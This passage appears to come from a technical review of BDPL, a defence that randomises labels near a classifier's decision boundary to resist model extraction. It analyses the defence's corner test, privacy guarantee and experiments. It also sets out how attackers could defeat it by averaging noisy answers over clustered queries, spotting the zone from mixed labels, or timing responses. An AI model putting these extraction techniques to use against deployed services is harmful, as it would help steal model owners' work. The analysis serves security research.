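and take a query with s(x) above zero. Shifting feature i by Δ in the right direction lowers s by Δ|wᵢ|. The feature with the largest weight lowers it most, so a corner flips if

s(x) < Δ · max|wᵢ|

The query's Euclidean distance from the boundary is D = s(x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Dividing both sides by ‖w‖ gives

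D < Δ · max|wᵢ| / ‖w‖

If only one feature has a non-zero weight, the fraction equals one and the test covers the whole zone. Decision trees that split on one feature at a time have boundary pieces like this, which makes them a good fit for the test. If all d weights are the same size, the fraction is 1/√d, and a corner flips only when

D < Δ/√d

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Zheng and colleagues used Δ = 1/7 for these images, which gives a limit of about 0.0026. If colour values run from −1 to 1, that is a third of one brightness step in one colour value. The resulting zone is about 55 times thinner than the 0.143 the owner asked for. Raising Δ can't fix this, because covering a Euclidean distance of 1/7 would take shifts of about 7.9, and colour values on that scale have a range of only 2.

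Under L1 distance the test still gives the correct answer here, but a zone of 1/7 is very small for an image. Changing every colour value by one brightness step moves the image by about 24 in L1 distance, which is about 169 times Δ.

Equal weights are the worst case for a flat boundary. If the boundary's orientation is random, the largest of its 3,072 weights is typically about 3.7 times their root-mean-square size, which raises the limit to roughly 0.01. That is still about fifteen times smaller than 1/7.

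Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the distance to a flat boundary along a random direction is, with high probability, on the order of √d times the shortest distance. They extended this result to boundaries with low enough curvature, and their measurements on deep image classifiers agreed well with the theory. A search that can combine directions finds a much closer boundary point. In a random subspace with 1% as many dimensions as the input, the nearest boundary point is only about ten times as far away as the nearest one overall. The corner test never combines features because, without a gradient, the server doesn't know whether to raise or lower each one, and there are 2ᵈ possible combinations.

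An attacker's line search can query points inside the intended zone that the test misses. Suppose the search starts from two images 40 units apart and approaches an equal-weight boundary head-on. The interval falls below 1/7 after nine halvings but stays above 0.0026 until the fourteenth. The queries in between can be inside the zone without flipping a corner. A search that continues to high precision will eventually trigger the test, but an attacker who accepts a distance of 0.01 may never trigger it.

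Curvature makes the problem worse, and with many features it takes surprisingly little. In the equal-weight case, a corner is a distance Δ from the query but only Δ/√d closer to the boundary, since almost all of the shift runs sideways. If the other class fills a sphere that bulges towards the query, its surface curves away as the corner moves sideways. For a sphere of radius R that almost touches the query, a corner lands inside only if

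R > Δ√d/2

With the CIFAR-10 settings, the right-hand side is about 4, so the server would not flag a query that was almost touching a sphere of radius 3. Across the distance Δ, a sphere of radius 4 departs from a flat sheet by only about 0.0026, or less than 2% of Δ. The boundary must therefore be much flatter for images than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. If the boundary instead curves around the query's own class, the flaw doesn't arise in this way, because the corners get closer to the boundary as they move sideways.

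### How real image classifiers compare

Real boundaries have more complicated shapes than planes or spheres. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes cross-sections of one network's boundary near a single data point, some of them flat and others highly curved. In cross-sections along random directions, the boundary is usually far from the data point. The paper also notes that random noise must be very strong to change most networks' labels, as the √d result would predict.

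Changing a single feature can still change the label. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), changing one pixel changed the label of 68.36% of the natural images in the Kaggle version of the CIFAR-10 test set. On the original CIFAR-10 set, *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates between 22.6% and 35.2% for three networks. These attacks search for the best pixel and may change all three of its colour values by any amount. The corner test moves one colour value by a fixed 1/7, a fourteenth of its range, so it should flip far fewer labels. The attack's success is also a reason to avoid a very large Δ, which would flag many ordinary photographs.

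In the BDPL experiments on CIFAR-10, the boundary test can have flagged no more than about 22% of ordinary test images. This is because utility stayed above 90%, meaning that fewer than 10% of those images changed label, and at the chosen settings BDPL returns a wrong label for about 46% of flagged queries. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare the boundary test's results with an independent distance estimate, so the share of near-boundary images that it missed is unknown.

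### The cost in model calls

A full test takes 2d model calls on top of the original prediction. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 6,144. Zheng gives average times per call of 70 to 90 microseconds for logistic regression, 400 to 500 for a small neural network and 600 to 700 for a convolutional network, the type used for the images. (In some digital copies of the journal article, the µ in these units has turned into an m. Read as milliseconds, the figures would put a CIFAR-10 test at over an hour.) Multiplying the times by the number of calls gives these estimates:

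| Data and model | Features | Calls | Time for a full test | Limit Δ/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, logistic regression | 113 | 226 | 16–20 milliseconds | 0.0118 |
| Mushrooms, small neural network | 113 | 226 | 90–113 milliseconds | 0.0118 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 784 | 1,568 | 0.9–1.1 seconds | 0.0051 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 3,072 | 6,144 | 3.7–4.3 seconds | 0.0026 |

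The last column uses Δ = 1/8 for mushrooms and 1/7 for images, and assumes a flat boundary with equal weights. The times assume that calls run one after another. A server that processes many inputs at once could shorten the wait, but it would still do all the computation.

For two-class models, the server can stop as soon as one corner flips, which saves many calls on queries near the boundary. A query far from the boundary, as most honest queries are supposed to be, has no flipped corner and needs all 2d calls.

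Zheng and colleagues also propose sampling, in which the server tries the corners for only N of the d features. With N = 100, a CIFAR-10 test takes 200 calls, or about an eighth of a second. Its success depends on how many features can flip the label. If 31 of the 3,072 can, a random sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If only one can, the chance is about 3%. Sampling therefore saves the most effort near the edge of the tested zone, where the test is already weakest because a query may have only one or two flipped corners. Zheng and colleagues don't report the N they used in their experiments.

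### Choosing the class on the other side

When a model has more than two classes, the server also has to find which class lies across the nearby boundary, because BDPL returns either the original label or that one. Zheng and colleagues call this the counter class and choose it by majority vote among the flipped corners. If a picture labelled "cat" has 40 flipped corners, of which 31 become "dog" and nine become "fox", the counter class is "dog". The server needs several flipped corners for a meaningful vote, so it can't always stop at the first, but sampling still keeps the number of calls down.

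The vote counts how many features lead to each class, so it can pick a class that isn't the nearest. Suppose shifting one feature by 0.2Δ would change the label from "cat" to "fox". The boundary with "dog" depends equally on four other features, and shifting any one of them alone by 0.8Δ would cross it. The vote is four to one for "dog", but "fox" is nearer in both L1 distance (0.2Δ against 0.8Δ) and Euclidean distance (0.2Δ against 0.4Δ). BDPL would therefore randomise between "cat" and "dog" even though the query is closest to the boundary with "fox".

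Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Considering only one counter class can concentrate the wrong labels on particular pairs of classes.

### Turning the test into a distance estimate

A later version of BDPL varies the randomisation with distance, so the server has to estimate how far each query is from the boundary. It does this by repeating the corner test with different values of Δ, its current guess at the distance. If the label changes at any corner, the boundary is closer than Δ, and the server halves Δ. If no label changes, it doubles Δ. The search stops at a chosen precision or after a set number of rounds.

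Taken literally, this rule would never settle. Suppose the boundary is flat and its L1 distance is 0.3. Starting from 1, the guesses fall to 0.5 and 0.25, then alternate between those two values. The distance must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.5, and an ordinary binary search can narrow that range by testing midpoints. Tests at 0.375 and then 0.3125 both flip a corner, which leaves an interval from 0.25 to 0.3125.

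Those five rounds could take up to 30,720 model calls for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 20 seconds at Zheng's timings. For a flat boundary, the result is an L1 distance, which in the equal-weight case would be about 55 times the Euclidean distance, so a query extremely close to the boundary could look far away. With a curved boundary, a large shift can also jump over a thin region of another class, so that the label doesn't flip and the search goes in the wrong direction.

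### Inner layers and gradients

Zheng and colleagues suspect that high dimensionality kept BDPL from performing at its best on image networks, whose inputs have thousands of features. They note that distance measures can behave unexpectedly in such spaces. They also worry that realistic inputs occupy only a small part of the input space. A photograph with one colour value shifted by 1/7 may fall outside that part, and the label the model gives it may be weak evidence of where the boundary lies among real photographs.

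They propose two remedies but leave both to future work. One is to run the corner test at an inner layer of the network, such as a bottleneck layer, which compresses the input into far fewer numbers. With 64 numbers, a full test would take 128 calls, each through only the rest of the network, and √d would fall from 55 to 8. The owner would have to give the defence access to the model's internals. Δ would also measure distance in the layer's features, which doesn't translate directly into changes to a photograph.

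The alternative is to use gradients, estimating the distance by dividing the margin by the length of its gradient. For the flat boundary with equal weights, one forward and one backward pass would replace 6,144 calls that miss most of the zone. For curved boundaries, the DeepFool algorithm repeats the estimate, moving the input a little each time until the label changes. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the length of the resulting change to the input as the distance to the boundary, for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

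Owners would still need to choose Δ for each model. When Elsayed and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an objective that widens margins instead of the standard one, the average estimated distance from test images to the boundary rose from about 70 to about 100 on their scale. A Δ chosen before such retraining would cover a different share of honest queries afterwards. This remedy also needs gradients, so it can't be used with decision trees, even though the reason for using labels alone was to work with any classifier.

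## Randomising the label of queries near the boundary

When the corner test flags a query, BDPL picks the label at random, with the true label slightly more likely than the wrong one. Refusing to answer would reveal that the boundary is near. Always returning the wrong label would only change the boundary's shape, and an attacker could map the new shape just as precisely.

### Randomised response

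The method comes from survey research, where Warner proposed it in 1965 for sensitive questions. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly draws a random number and gives the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite with probability 0.25, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person cheated.

The survey can still estimate the share of respondents who have cheated. If that share is π, the share who answer "yes" is 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π). When 40% answer "yes", π must be about 30%.

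In BDPL, the server is the respondent and the true label is the sensitive answer. The attacker is the surveyor and wants to cancel the noise in the same way.

### Boundary differential privacy

A line search finds the boundary by checking whether two nearby queries have different labels. Zheng and colleagues therefore set out to hide whether two true labels agree. Take two queries in the boundary-sensitive zone, with true labels y₁ and y₂, and write A(y₁) and A(y₂) for the labels the server returns. The defence satisfies ε-boundary differential privacy if, for every such pair,

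e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

The fraction in the middle is the odds that the true labels agree, given the two answers. The owner chooses ε, called the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.01, the odds must lie between 0.990 and 1.010, so the attacker's estimate of the probability of agreement must lie between 49.75% and 50.25%. At ε = 0.64, the largest value in the experiments, the estimate can reach 65.5%.

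### Deriving the flip probability

Suppose the server returns the true label with probability p and the wrong one with probability ρ = 1 − p. If the two returned labels match, there are two ways for the true labels to agree: the server kept both, with probability p², or flipped both, with probability ρ². If the true labels differ, the server must have flipped exactly one of them, which has probability 2pρ. The odds of agreement are therefore

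(p² + ρ²) / (2pρ)

If the returned labels differ, the odds are the reciprocal of this fraction, so setting the fraction equal to e^ε meets both limits in the definition exactly.

To solve for ρ, write p = 1/2 + t and ρ = 1/2 − t. Then p² + ρ² = 1/2 + 2t² and 2pρ = 1/2 − 2t², so

(1 + 4t²) / (1 − 4t²) = e^ε

t = ½ · √((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)) = √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and the flip probability is

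ρ = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

The equation has a second solution with the plus and minus signs swapped. It hides agreement between labels equally well but makes the server return the wrong label more often than the right one, so Zheng and colleagues discard it.

Most of their experiments use ε = 0.01, for which the formula ρ = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε) gives ρ ≈ 0.465. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, report 0.48 for the same setting, but the formula gives that value only if ε is about 0.0032.

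For small ε, the gap between ρ and one half is about √(ε/8), so halving the gap requires dividing ε by four. Even at ε = 0.01, the API returns the true label 53.5% of the time and the other label 46.5% of the time.

### How this differs from ordinary differential privacy

Ordinary differential privacy protects the records in a dataset. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023), in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets x and y that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs, a randomised algorithm M must satisfy

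Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

If a hospital trains a model with ordinary differential privacy, an outsider who sees the model can learn very little about whether a particular patient was in the training data. Boundary differential privacy instead limits what a pair of answers reveals about whether the two true labels agree, and only for queries inside the zone near the decision boundary. It provides no privacy guarantee for the patients.

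The two definitions also condition on different things. The ordinary definition compares the probabilities of an output under two datasets, so it doesn't depend on an attacker's prior beliefs. The boundary version uses the probability that the true labels agree given the outputs, which does depend on those beliefs. The derivation above assumes that all four combinations of true labels are equally likely beforehand. Zheng and colleagues come close to stating this when they assume that the attacker has no prior information about the boundary.

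Attackers usually know something about the labels before they query. Two queries that are very close together almost certainly have the same label, and an attacker might put the odds of this at 99 to 1 before seeing any answers. Randomising the answers cannot lower those odds to 1.01 to 1. But if both labels are equally likely beforehand, the answers can multiply the odds by at most 1.01, to about 100 to 1. The guarantee is more useful when read as this limit on how much the answers can change the odds.

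The limit is looser for an attacker who already knows one of the two labels. Agreement then depends only on the other label, and a single answer shifts the odds on that label by a factor of p/ρ = 0.535/0.465, or about 1.15. If the record to protect is a single label, the ordinary differential privacy budget is ln 1.15, or about 0.14, which is fourteen times the 0.01 in the definition. A reader used to ordinary differential privacy could therefore easily overestimate the protection.

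Demelius and colleagues explain that ordinary privacy budgets also add up, so running two algorithms with budget ε each gives a combined guarantee of 2ε. A service that adds noise to its predictions uses more of its budget with every answer, so it must limit how many it gives. The boundary definition covers one pair of answers and doesn't add up the budget across queries, although Zheng and colleagues claim that its protection holds for any number of queries.

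### BDPL step by step

For a model with two classes, the server handles each query as follows:

1. It looks the query up in a cache. If the cache holds an answer, the server returns it and stops.
2. It runs the model to get the true label.
3. It runs the corner test, stopping as soon as one corner has a different label.
4. If no corner flips, it returns the true label.
5. If a corner flips, it returns the true label with probability 1 − ρ and the other label with probability ρ. It stores the result in the cache before sending it.

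The loan model from the corner-test example approves when x₁ + x₂ is above zero. The query (0.05, 0.04) has the true label "approve", and the test flags it. The server draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flips the label if the number is below 0.465. It draws 0.31, so it stores and returns "reject". Anyone who later sends exactly (0.05, 0.04) gets the stored "reject" without a new draw.

Without the cache, a client could send the same query a hundred times and see which label came back more often. The published algorithm looks up cached labels by query, not by client, so an attacker who repeats a query from several accounts gets the same label each time.

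The cache also makes mistakes permanent, so an honest applicant with these figures can't get a wrong label corrected by asking again. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) objects that BDPL makes the provider deliberately return incorrect labels "with a low probability". That probability is low only when averaged over all queries. For a borderline case it is 46.5%, and Zheng and colleagues list disease diagnosis and malware detection, where borderline cases matter most, among the uses for two-class models.

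Stopping early may also leak information through response times. A flagged query takes less time than an unflagged one because the server needn't try all the corners, and a cached answer is faster still. A client who measured response times might be able to tell that a query was near the boundary, whatever label came back. An owner could prevent this by making every response take the same time, but neither of the two BDPL papers discusses the problem.

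BDPL alters only labels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop attacks that use probabilities, so the defence makes sense only if the API hides its class scores.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the server flips the label only to the counter class chosen by the corner test, with the same probability as in the two-class case. If a picture's true label is "cat" and its counter class is "dog", the server returns "cat" 53.5% of the time and "dog" 46.5% of the time.

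This treats a boundary among many classes as a collection of two-class boundaries, and the guarantee applies to each separately. The guarantee doesn't hide which two classes the model was deciding between. An attacker who gets "cat" for a picture near the boundary between cats and dogs still learns that the model didn't choose any of the eight other classes in CIFAR-10.

This restriction has an advantage for honest clients, because the wrong answer is at least plausible, whereas the score-noise defence of Aithal and Li can return a class unrelated to the picture. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a later version could use k-ary randomised response to spread the wrong labels over all the classes, but they say it would need significant changes to satisfy their definition.

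### Noise that fades with distance

BDPL's chance of returning a wrong label drops abruptly to zero at the edge of its zone. With Δ = 1/8, the chance is 46.5% for a query at a distance of 0.124 and zero at 0.126.

The journal version of the work adds a "zone-less" variant, in which noise fades gradually. The server estimates the query's distance to the boundary and computes its sensitivity

s(x) = Δ / dist(x, f)

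This is 1 at a distance of Δ, larger for closer queries and smaller for more distant ones. The server then divides the privacy budget by the sensitivity,

c = ε / s(x) = ε · dist(x, f) / Δ

and uses c in place of ε in the formula for the flip probability. A query on the boundary has c = 0 and gets a fair coin toss. Farther away, c grows and the true label becomes more likely.

At ε = 0.16 and Δ = 1/8, c is 1.28 times the distance. For a query at a distance of 1, the numerator is √(e^2.56 − 1) ≈ 3.455 and the denominator is 2 + 2 × 3.597 ≈ 9.193. Their quotient is about 0.376, which gives ρ ≈ 0.12. The table compares this variant with ordinary BDPL at the settings used in the experiments.

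| Distance to the boundary | BDPL, ε = 0.01 | Zone-less, ε = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.465 | 0.40 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

With these settings, the zone-less variant flips labels more often than BDPL within about 1/128 of the boundary and outside the zone, and less often in the rest of the zone. Much of its noise therefore falls on queries whose labels BDPL would leave unchanged. Features run only from −1 to 1, yet one in eight queries a full unit from the boundary gets a wrong label.

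The budget has to be larger than BDPL's for this reason. At ε = 0.01, the zone-less variant would flip 40% of labels at a distance of 1.

Zheng and colleagues give a proof that c never exceeds 2ε/Δ, which would limit how weak the protection can become. The proof assumes that no query is more than 2 units from the boundary. This holds for a single feature between −1 and 1, but it can fail with more features. If there are three such features and the boundary is where they sum to zero, the point (1, 1, 1) is at an L1 distance of 3. The error affects only queries far from the boundary, from which an attacker learns little about its exact position.

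### Results against line search

The main experiments use three public datasets with about a hundred features each. Mushrooms has 8,124 records labelled poisonous or edible. Adult has 48,842 census records, used once to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and once to predict race. The General Social Survey has 16,127 records labelled by how happy the respondent is. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with 20 hidden neurons for each of the four tasks, making eight models in total.

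The attacker starts from four inputs with different labels, runs line searches between them and trains a replica with the same model type and training settings as the original. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, BDPL lowered the extraction rate by up to 12 percentage points compared with no defence. It lowered the rate by only 5 to 6 points for the neural networks that predicted race and happiness. BDPL had no clear effect below about 5,000 queries.

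These extraction rates are for sensitive queries, meaning evaluation inputs near the boundary. BDPL should harm a replica most there, so the extraction rate probably fell less over all inputs. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that the extraction rate could still approach 90% when the attacker made many queries. They also criticise the lack of guidance on setting the privacy budget.

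Utility, the share of ordinary test queries whose label comes back unaltered, stayed above 80% for seven of the eight models and was close to 90% for four of them. The exception was the logistic regression trained on Adult. Zheng and colleagues explain that this model has the fewest parameters, so BDPL must randomise more queries to keep the same level of privacy. But the flip probability inside the zone is the same for every model. If q is the share of honest queries that the corner test flags, then

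Utility = 1 − ρ · q

With ρ = 0.465, utility below 80% means the test flagged more than 43% of the honest queries. For the Adult model, the assumption that most honest queries lie far from the boundary was barely true, if at all.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the trade-off favours the model's owner. In one experiment the attacker needed 15,000 queries to raise the extraction rate from 90% to 97%, and BDPL cancelled that gain with an 11% loss of utility. They compare the attacker's 15,000 wasted queries with about 1,500 altered answers. But the attacker loses those queries only once, while honest clients get about one wrong answer in nine for as long as the defence is on.

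On Mushrooms and the General Social Survey at ε = 0.16, the zone-less variant reduced extraction further at a similar utility of just over 80%. For logistic regression the extra reduction was 4 points, and the effect began earlier, below 5,000 queries. The difference may arise because an attacker's first queries are often far from the boundary, where only the zone-less variant adds noise.

### What the settings change

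Widening the zone from Δ = 1/64 to Δ = 1/8 lowered the extraction rate by up to 12 points for logistic regression and up to 10 for neural networks. For the neural networks, going from 1/64 to 1/32 changed little.

Lowering the privacy budget ε, which adds noise to the same queries, reduced extraction less than adding noise to more queries. Cutting ε from 0.64 to 0.01 raises the flip probability from 22% to 46.5%, but it lowered the extraction rate by no more than 4 points. A replica trained on thousands of answers can average out a lot of noise, as long as the true label is still the more common one.

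The pattern reverses in the variant without a zone, because ε also controls how far from the boundary the noise extends. The same cut in ε lowered the extraction rate by up to 25 percentage points for logistic regression and 15 for neural networks, but it also changed utility by 35 percentage points. The setting that gave the strongest protection in these experiments therefore also gave honest users wrong answers to more than a third of their queries.

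### Comparison with flipping labels everywhere

An owner could skip the corner test and flip every label with the same small probability. Zheng and colleagues compared BDPL with this simpler defence on the Mushrooms logistic regression. They added random flips one at a time until the replica's overall extraction rate roughly matched that under BDPL, then looked at sensitive queries alone.

On queries near the boundary, the extraction rate was 5 to 7 percentage points lower with BDPL. The paper reports this as 30% to 50% more errors by the replica, which implies that the replica's error rate on these queries rose from roughly 15% to just over 20%. BDPL evidently concentrates the damage near the boundary, as intended.

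This doesn't establish that BDPL is the better defence overall. The two defences had equal overall extraction rates, so the replicas were about equally good across all inputs. An owner would also want to know which defence altered fewer answers, but Zheng and colleagues don't give the utility of uniform flipping. BDPL has a clear advantage if the thief cares about the exact position of the boundary, for instance to disguise malware. The experiment doesn't show a difference if the thief wants a working product.

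### Results against attacks on image models

ActiveThief, an attack that Pal and others published in 2020, was the harder test. It needs no data from the original model's task. The attacker labels a random set of unrelated images through the API and trains a rough replica on them. Then, for a fixed number of rounds, the attacker chooses more images to label and retrains the replica on all the images labelled so far.

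Zheng and colleagues used images from ImageNet to attack convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with Δ = 1/7 and ε = 0.01. They chose the images either at random or by combining a method that favours variety with DeepFool, which favours images close to the replica's boundary.

| How ActiveThief chose images | Fall in extraction rate, MNIST | Fall in extraction rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
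| At random | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| For variety and closeness to the boundary | 4 points | 2.7 points |

Utility stayed above 90% for both models. The larger falls for the boundary-seeking attack fit the theory that BDPL hurts attackers in proportion to how often they query near the boundary. But all four falls are small, and they aren't directly comparable with the 12 points for line search, because here the researchers measured the extraction rate on ordinary test images, most of which the corner test wouldn't flag.

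On MNIST, the effect was clearly greater at Δ = 1/4 than at any of the smaller values tested, down to 1/32. As before, changing ε made less difference. The greater effect at Δ = 1/4 would be expected if the corner test covers only a small part of the intended zone for inputs with hundreds of features, because raising Δ would then protect more of the truly sensitive queries.

Zheng and colleagues defend BDPL by noting that an attacker can use natural data only where it is easy to obtain, as with pictures and text. Genetic data is usually proprietary, so an attacker copying a genetic model might have to invent inputs and search for the boundary.

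### Weighing the attacker's gain against the client's loss

Lowering the extraction rate tends to lower utility too, and an owner can't judge from separate results how much utility to give up for a lower extraction rate. Xian and colleagues measure both on the same scale. For a classifier that returns only labels, the server's utility is what the BDPL papers call utility, and the attacker's utility is the extraction rate. For other kinds of model, the framework replaces the share of errors with any bounded measure of loss. Xian and colleagues plot each pairing of a defence with an attack as a point, with the server's utility on the horizontal axis and the attacker's on the vertical. The two are equal on the 45° line through the origin. An owner wants to be below that line, where honest clients get better answers than the thief's replica would give.

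They then prove that a defence much like BDPL gives the attacker the same average utility as the server. Suppose the server answers queries in some region by tossing a fair coin and answers truthfully elsewhere. Suppose also that a second model gives the opposite label to the original everywhere in that region and agrees with it outside. If the region holds 20% of all queries, the coin tosses alter 10% of the answers, so the server's utility is 90%. Both models disagree with 10% of the noisy answers, so an attacker who looks for the model with the fewest disagreements can't tell them apart and has to guess. The guess is equally likely to give a perfect copy or one that is right on only 80% of inputs, so the attacker's average utility is also 90%.

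Xian and colleagues present BDPL as a real example of this defence, with the boundary-sensitive zone as the region. One difference from the defence described here is that BDPL's flip probability isn't one half. At ρ = 0.465, the original disagrees with 9.3% of the noisy answers in this example and the rival with 10.7%, so an attacker who sends enough queries can tell them apart. Xian and colleagues' appendix includes a proposition that if the flip probability is below one half for every query, an attacker who minimises the expected disagreement recovers the original exactly. The result is about averages over the whole distribution of queries and doesn't give a number of queries that would be enough.

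The rival that the proof assumes may also not exist. BDPL's zone lies on both sides of the boundary, so the rival would have to reverse the labels on both sides, but only inside the zone. Its labels would then change three times along a line that crosses the zone. A neural network might be able to produce this pattern, but a logistic regression can't, because it has a single flat boundary. The proof therefore leaves out half of the models in the BDPL experiments that Xian and colleagues cite.

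They support their reading with the published results for Mushrooms and Adult. At 1,000 queries, the server's utility was around 90% and the attacker's around 62%. By 20,000 queries, both had moved towards 80%, which is on the 45° line. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the server's utility is measured on ordinary test records, while the attacker's is the extraction rate on sensitive queries. On a common set of inputs, the attacker's figure would probably be higher, which would put BDPL above the line, on the attacker's side.

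### Could the noise be better placed?

The framework also suggests that a defence can hinder the attacker more than random noise around the boundary does, with the same number of wrong answers. Xian and colleagues give two examples with a flat boundary in three dimensions and a defence that distorts the model's score with a sine wave. In the first, the altered answers fall evenly on both sides of the boundary. The server's utility drops to 86%, yet the attacker still reaches 92%. In the second, most of the attacker's queries belong to one class, and the distortion makes the rarer class look more common than it is. The server keeps a utility of 98%, while the attacker reaches only 90%. The errors largely cancel out in the first example but all push the replica in the same direction in the second.

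The researchers also let the attacker choose queries with the defence in mind. In their game, the attacker picks the queries, the server picks the most damaging defence from a fixed list, and the attacker trains a replica on the answers. In a two-dimensional example, some of the attacker's queries gradually moved from the area with altered labels into the clean area, while others settled on the boundary of the distorted model. In a test on handwritten 2s and 8s, nearly all the results lay above the 45° line. None of these experiments included BDPL, but an attacker who knew its settings would have the same reason to move some queries outside the zone.

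*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) develops the approach further by measuring a defence by the error the best available attack would still make on the hardest model of a given type. It compares two defences only if they degrade the service to honest clients equally. By that rule, the test of BDPL against uniform flipping should have compared them at equal shares of altered answers instead of equal extraction rates.

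Their main conclusion is that independent noise, drawn afresh for each query, gives poor protection. Most of their analysis concerns models that return a number. With nearest neighbours, a standard learning method, the attacker's squared error after n queries shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)) under independent noise, where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes 64 times as many queries. If the owner instead uses noise that stays correlated across many queries, the error shrinks as n^(−γ), where γ depends on the correlation and can be small. At γ = 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many queries.

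Wang and colleagues therefore recommend noise whose structure depends on the queries and on the attack the owner expects. BDPL partly meets this recommendation, since a query's position determines whether it gets any noise. But except for exact repeats, which the cache catches, the server draws noise independently for each flagged query, even when two queries are almost identical.

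## Recovering the true label by averaging over many queries

The flip probability gives some reason to doubt Zheng and colleagues' claim that BDPL protects the decision boundary however many queries an attacker makes. At ε = 0.01, the server still returns the true label 53.5% of the time inside the boundary-sensitive zone. If the noise is independent between answers, an attacker can estimate the true label by collecting many answers about it and taking the majority.

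### How many answers settle one label

Suppose an attacker has n independent answers about one label, each wrong with probability ρ. On average, the true label leads the wrong one by n(1 − 2ρ) answers. When ρ is close to one half, random variation in that lead has a standard deviation of about √n. The lead grows faster than the variation, so the majority is eventually almost certain to be right. For 95% confidence, the average lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations:

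n(1 − 2ρ) ≈ 1.645 · √n, so n ≈ 2.7 / (1 − 2ρ)²

With BDPL's formula for ρ, the factor becomes

1 / (1 − 2ρ)² = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

which is roughly 2/ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.01 it is about 200, and settling one label takes about 540 answers. The typical result is 289 votes to 251. At ε = 0.64 the factor is about 3.2, and seven answers are enough.

For small ε, the number of answers needed to determine a label is about 5.4/ε. If boundary privacy budgets added up as ordinary ones do, determining a label would use a total budget of about 5.4, however the owner divided it between answers. At ε = 0.01, every pair of answers can satisfy BDPL's definition even though 540 answers together reveal the label.

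An extraction attack needs many labels, so 95% confidence in each isn't enough. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general result for this case. Suppose an attack needs Q queries when there is no noise, and fails with probability at most δ. If every input's flip probability is at most ρ, and ρ is below one half, an attacker who repeats each query and takes the majority can succeed with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

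8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · Q · ln(Q/δ)

queries. For an attack that takes 900 noiseless queries, with δ = 0.05, this comes to about 14 million at ε = 0.01 and 230,000 at ε = 0.64. The 8 is generous. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on majority votes, allows a 2 instead, which cuts the first figure to about 3.5 million.

With many classes, voting can work even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class server returned the true class 28% of the time and each of the others 8%, the true class would be the most common answer over many queries. The k-ary version of BDPL that Zheng and colleagues suggest could therefore be vulnerable to averaging too.

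### The price of extracting a linear model through noise

Repeating every query is wasteful, because a learner that tolerates noise can combine answers to different queries. For a halfspace with d features and labels that are each wrong with probability at most ρ, the published bound is on the order of

d / (1 − 2ρ)² · log(1/error)

queries, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite two algorithms that achieve it. One is a modified perceptron that picks its queries from a stream of randomly drawn inputs, and the other creates its own queries. Noise therefore multiplies the noiseless cost by the same 1/(1 − 2ρ)² as before. The words "at most" are important here, because BDPL flips labels inside its zone and nowhere else.

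Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured the cost on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features. Extracting it to within an error of 0.0001 took 900 queries without a defence, or $0.09 at Amazon's 2019 rates. When the server flipped each label with probability 0.4, it took 36,546 queries, or $3.65. That is about 40 times as many, whereas the formula gives 25. The two runs used different algorithms, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The noise-tolerant algorithm must be given the flip probability in advance.

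BDPL's factor of 200 at ε = 0.01 is eight times the 25 in that experiment. Scaling up gives about 290,000 queries, which would cost $29. This extrapolation assumes that every answer is noisy and that the noise is independent between queries. It suggests that BDPL would make a linear model several hundred times as expensive to copy, though copying it would still be cheap.

### What the cache prevents

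BDPL caches the label it returns for each query, so repeating the exact query always gives the same label. This prevents the simplest kind of averaging, so the majority-vote result above doesn't apply directly to BDPL.

Two inputs that differ only in the sixth decimal place get separate random draws, though their true labels are almost certainly the same. Answers to 540 inputs packed closely together are therefore as useful as 540 independent answers to one input, unless the decision boundary runs through the cluster. In that case, the attacker has already located the boundary to within the cluster's width. The modified perceptron doesn't rely on repeated queries, since it picks its inputs at random from a continuous range and practically never picks the same one twice.

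The noise can also reveal where the zone is. Five independent answers from inside it will include both labels about 93% of the time, while five neighbouring queries well outside it all get the same label. Mixed labels among a few neighbouring queries therefore reveal as much as a refusal to answer, which BDPL was designed to avoid.

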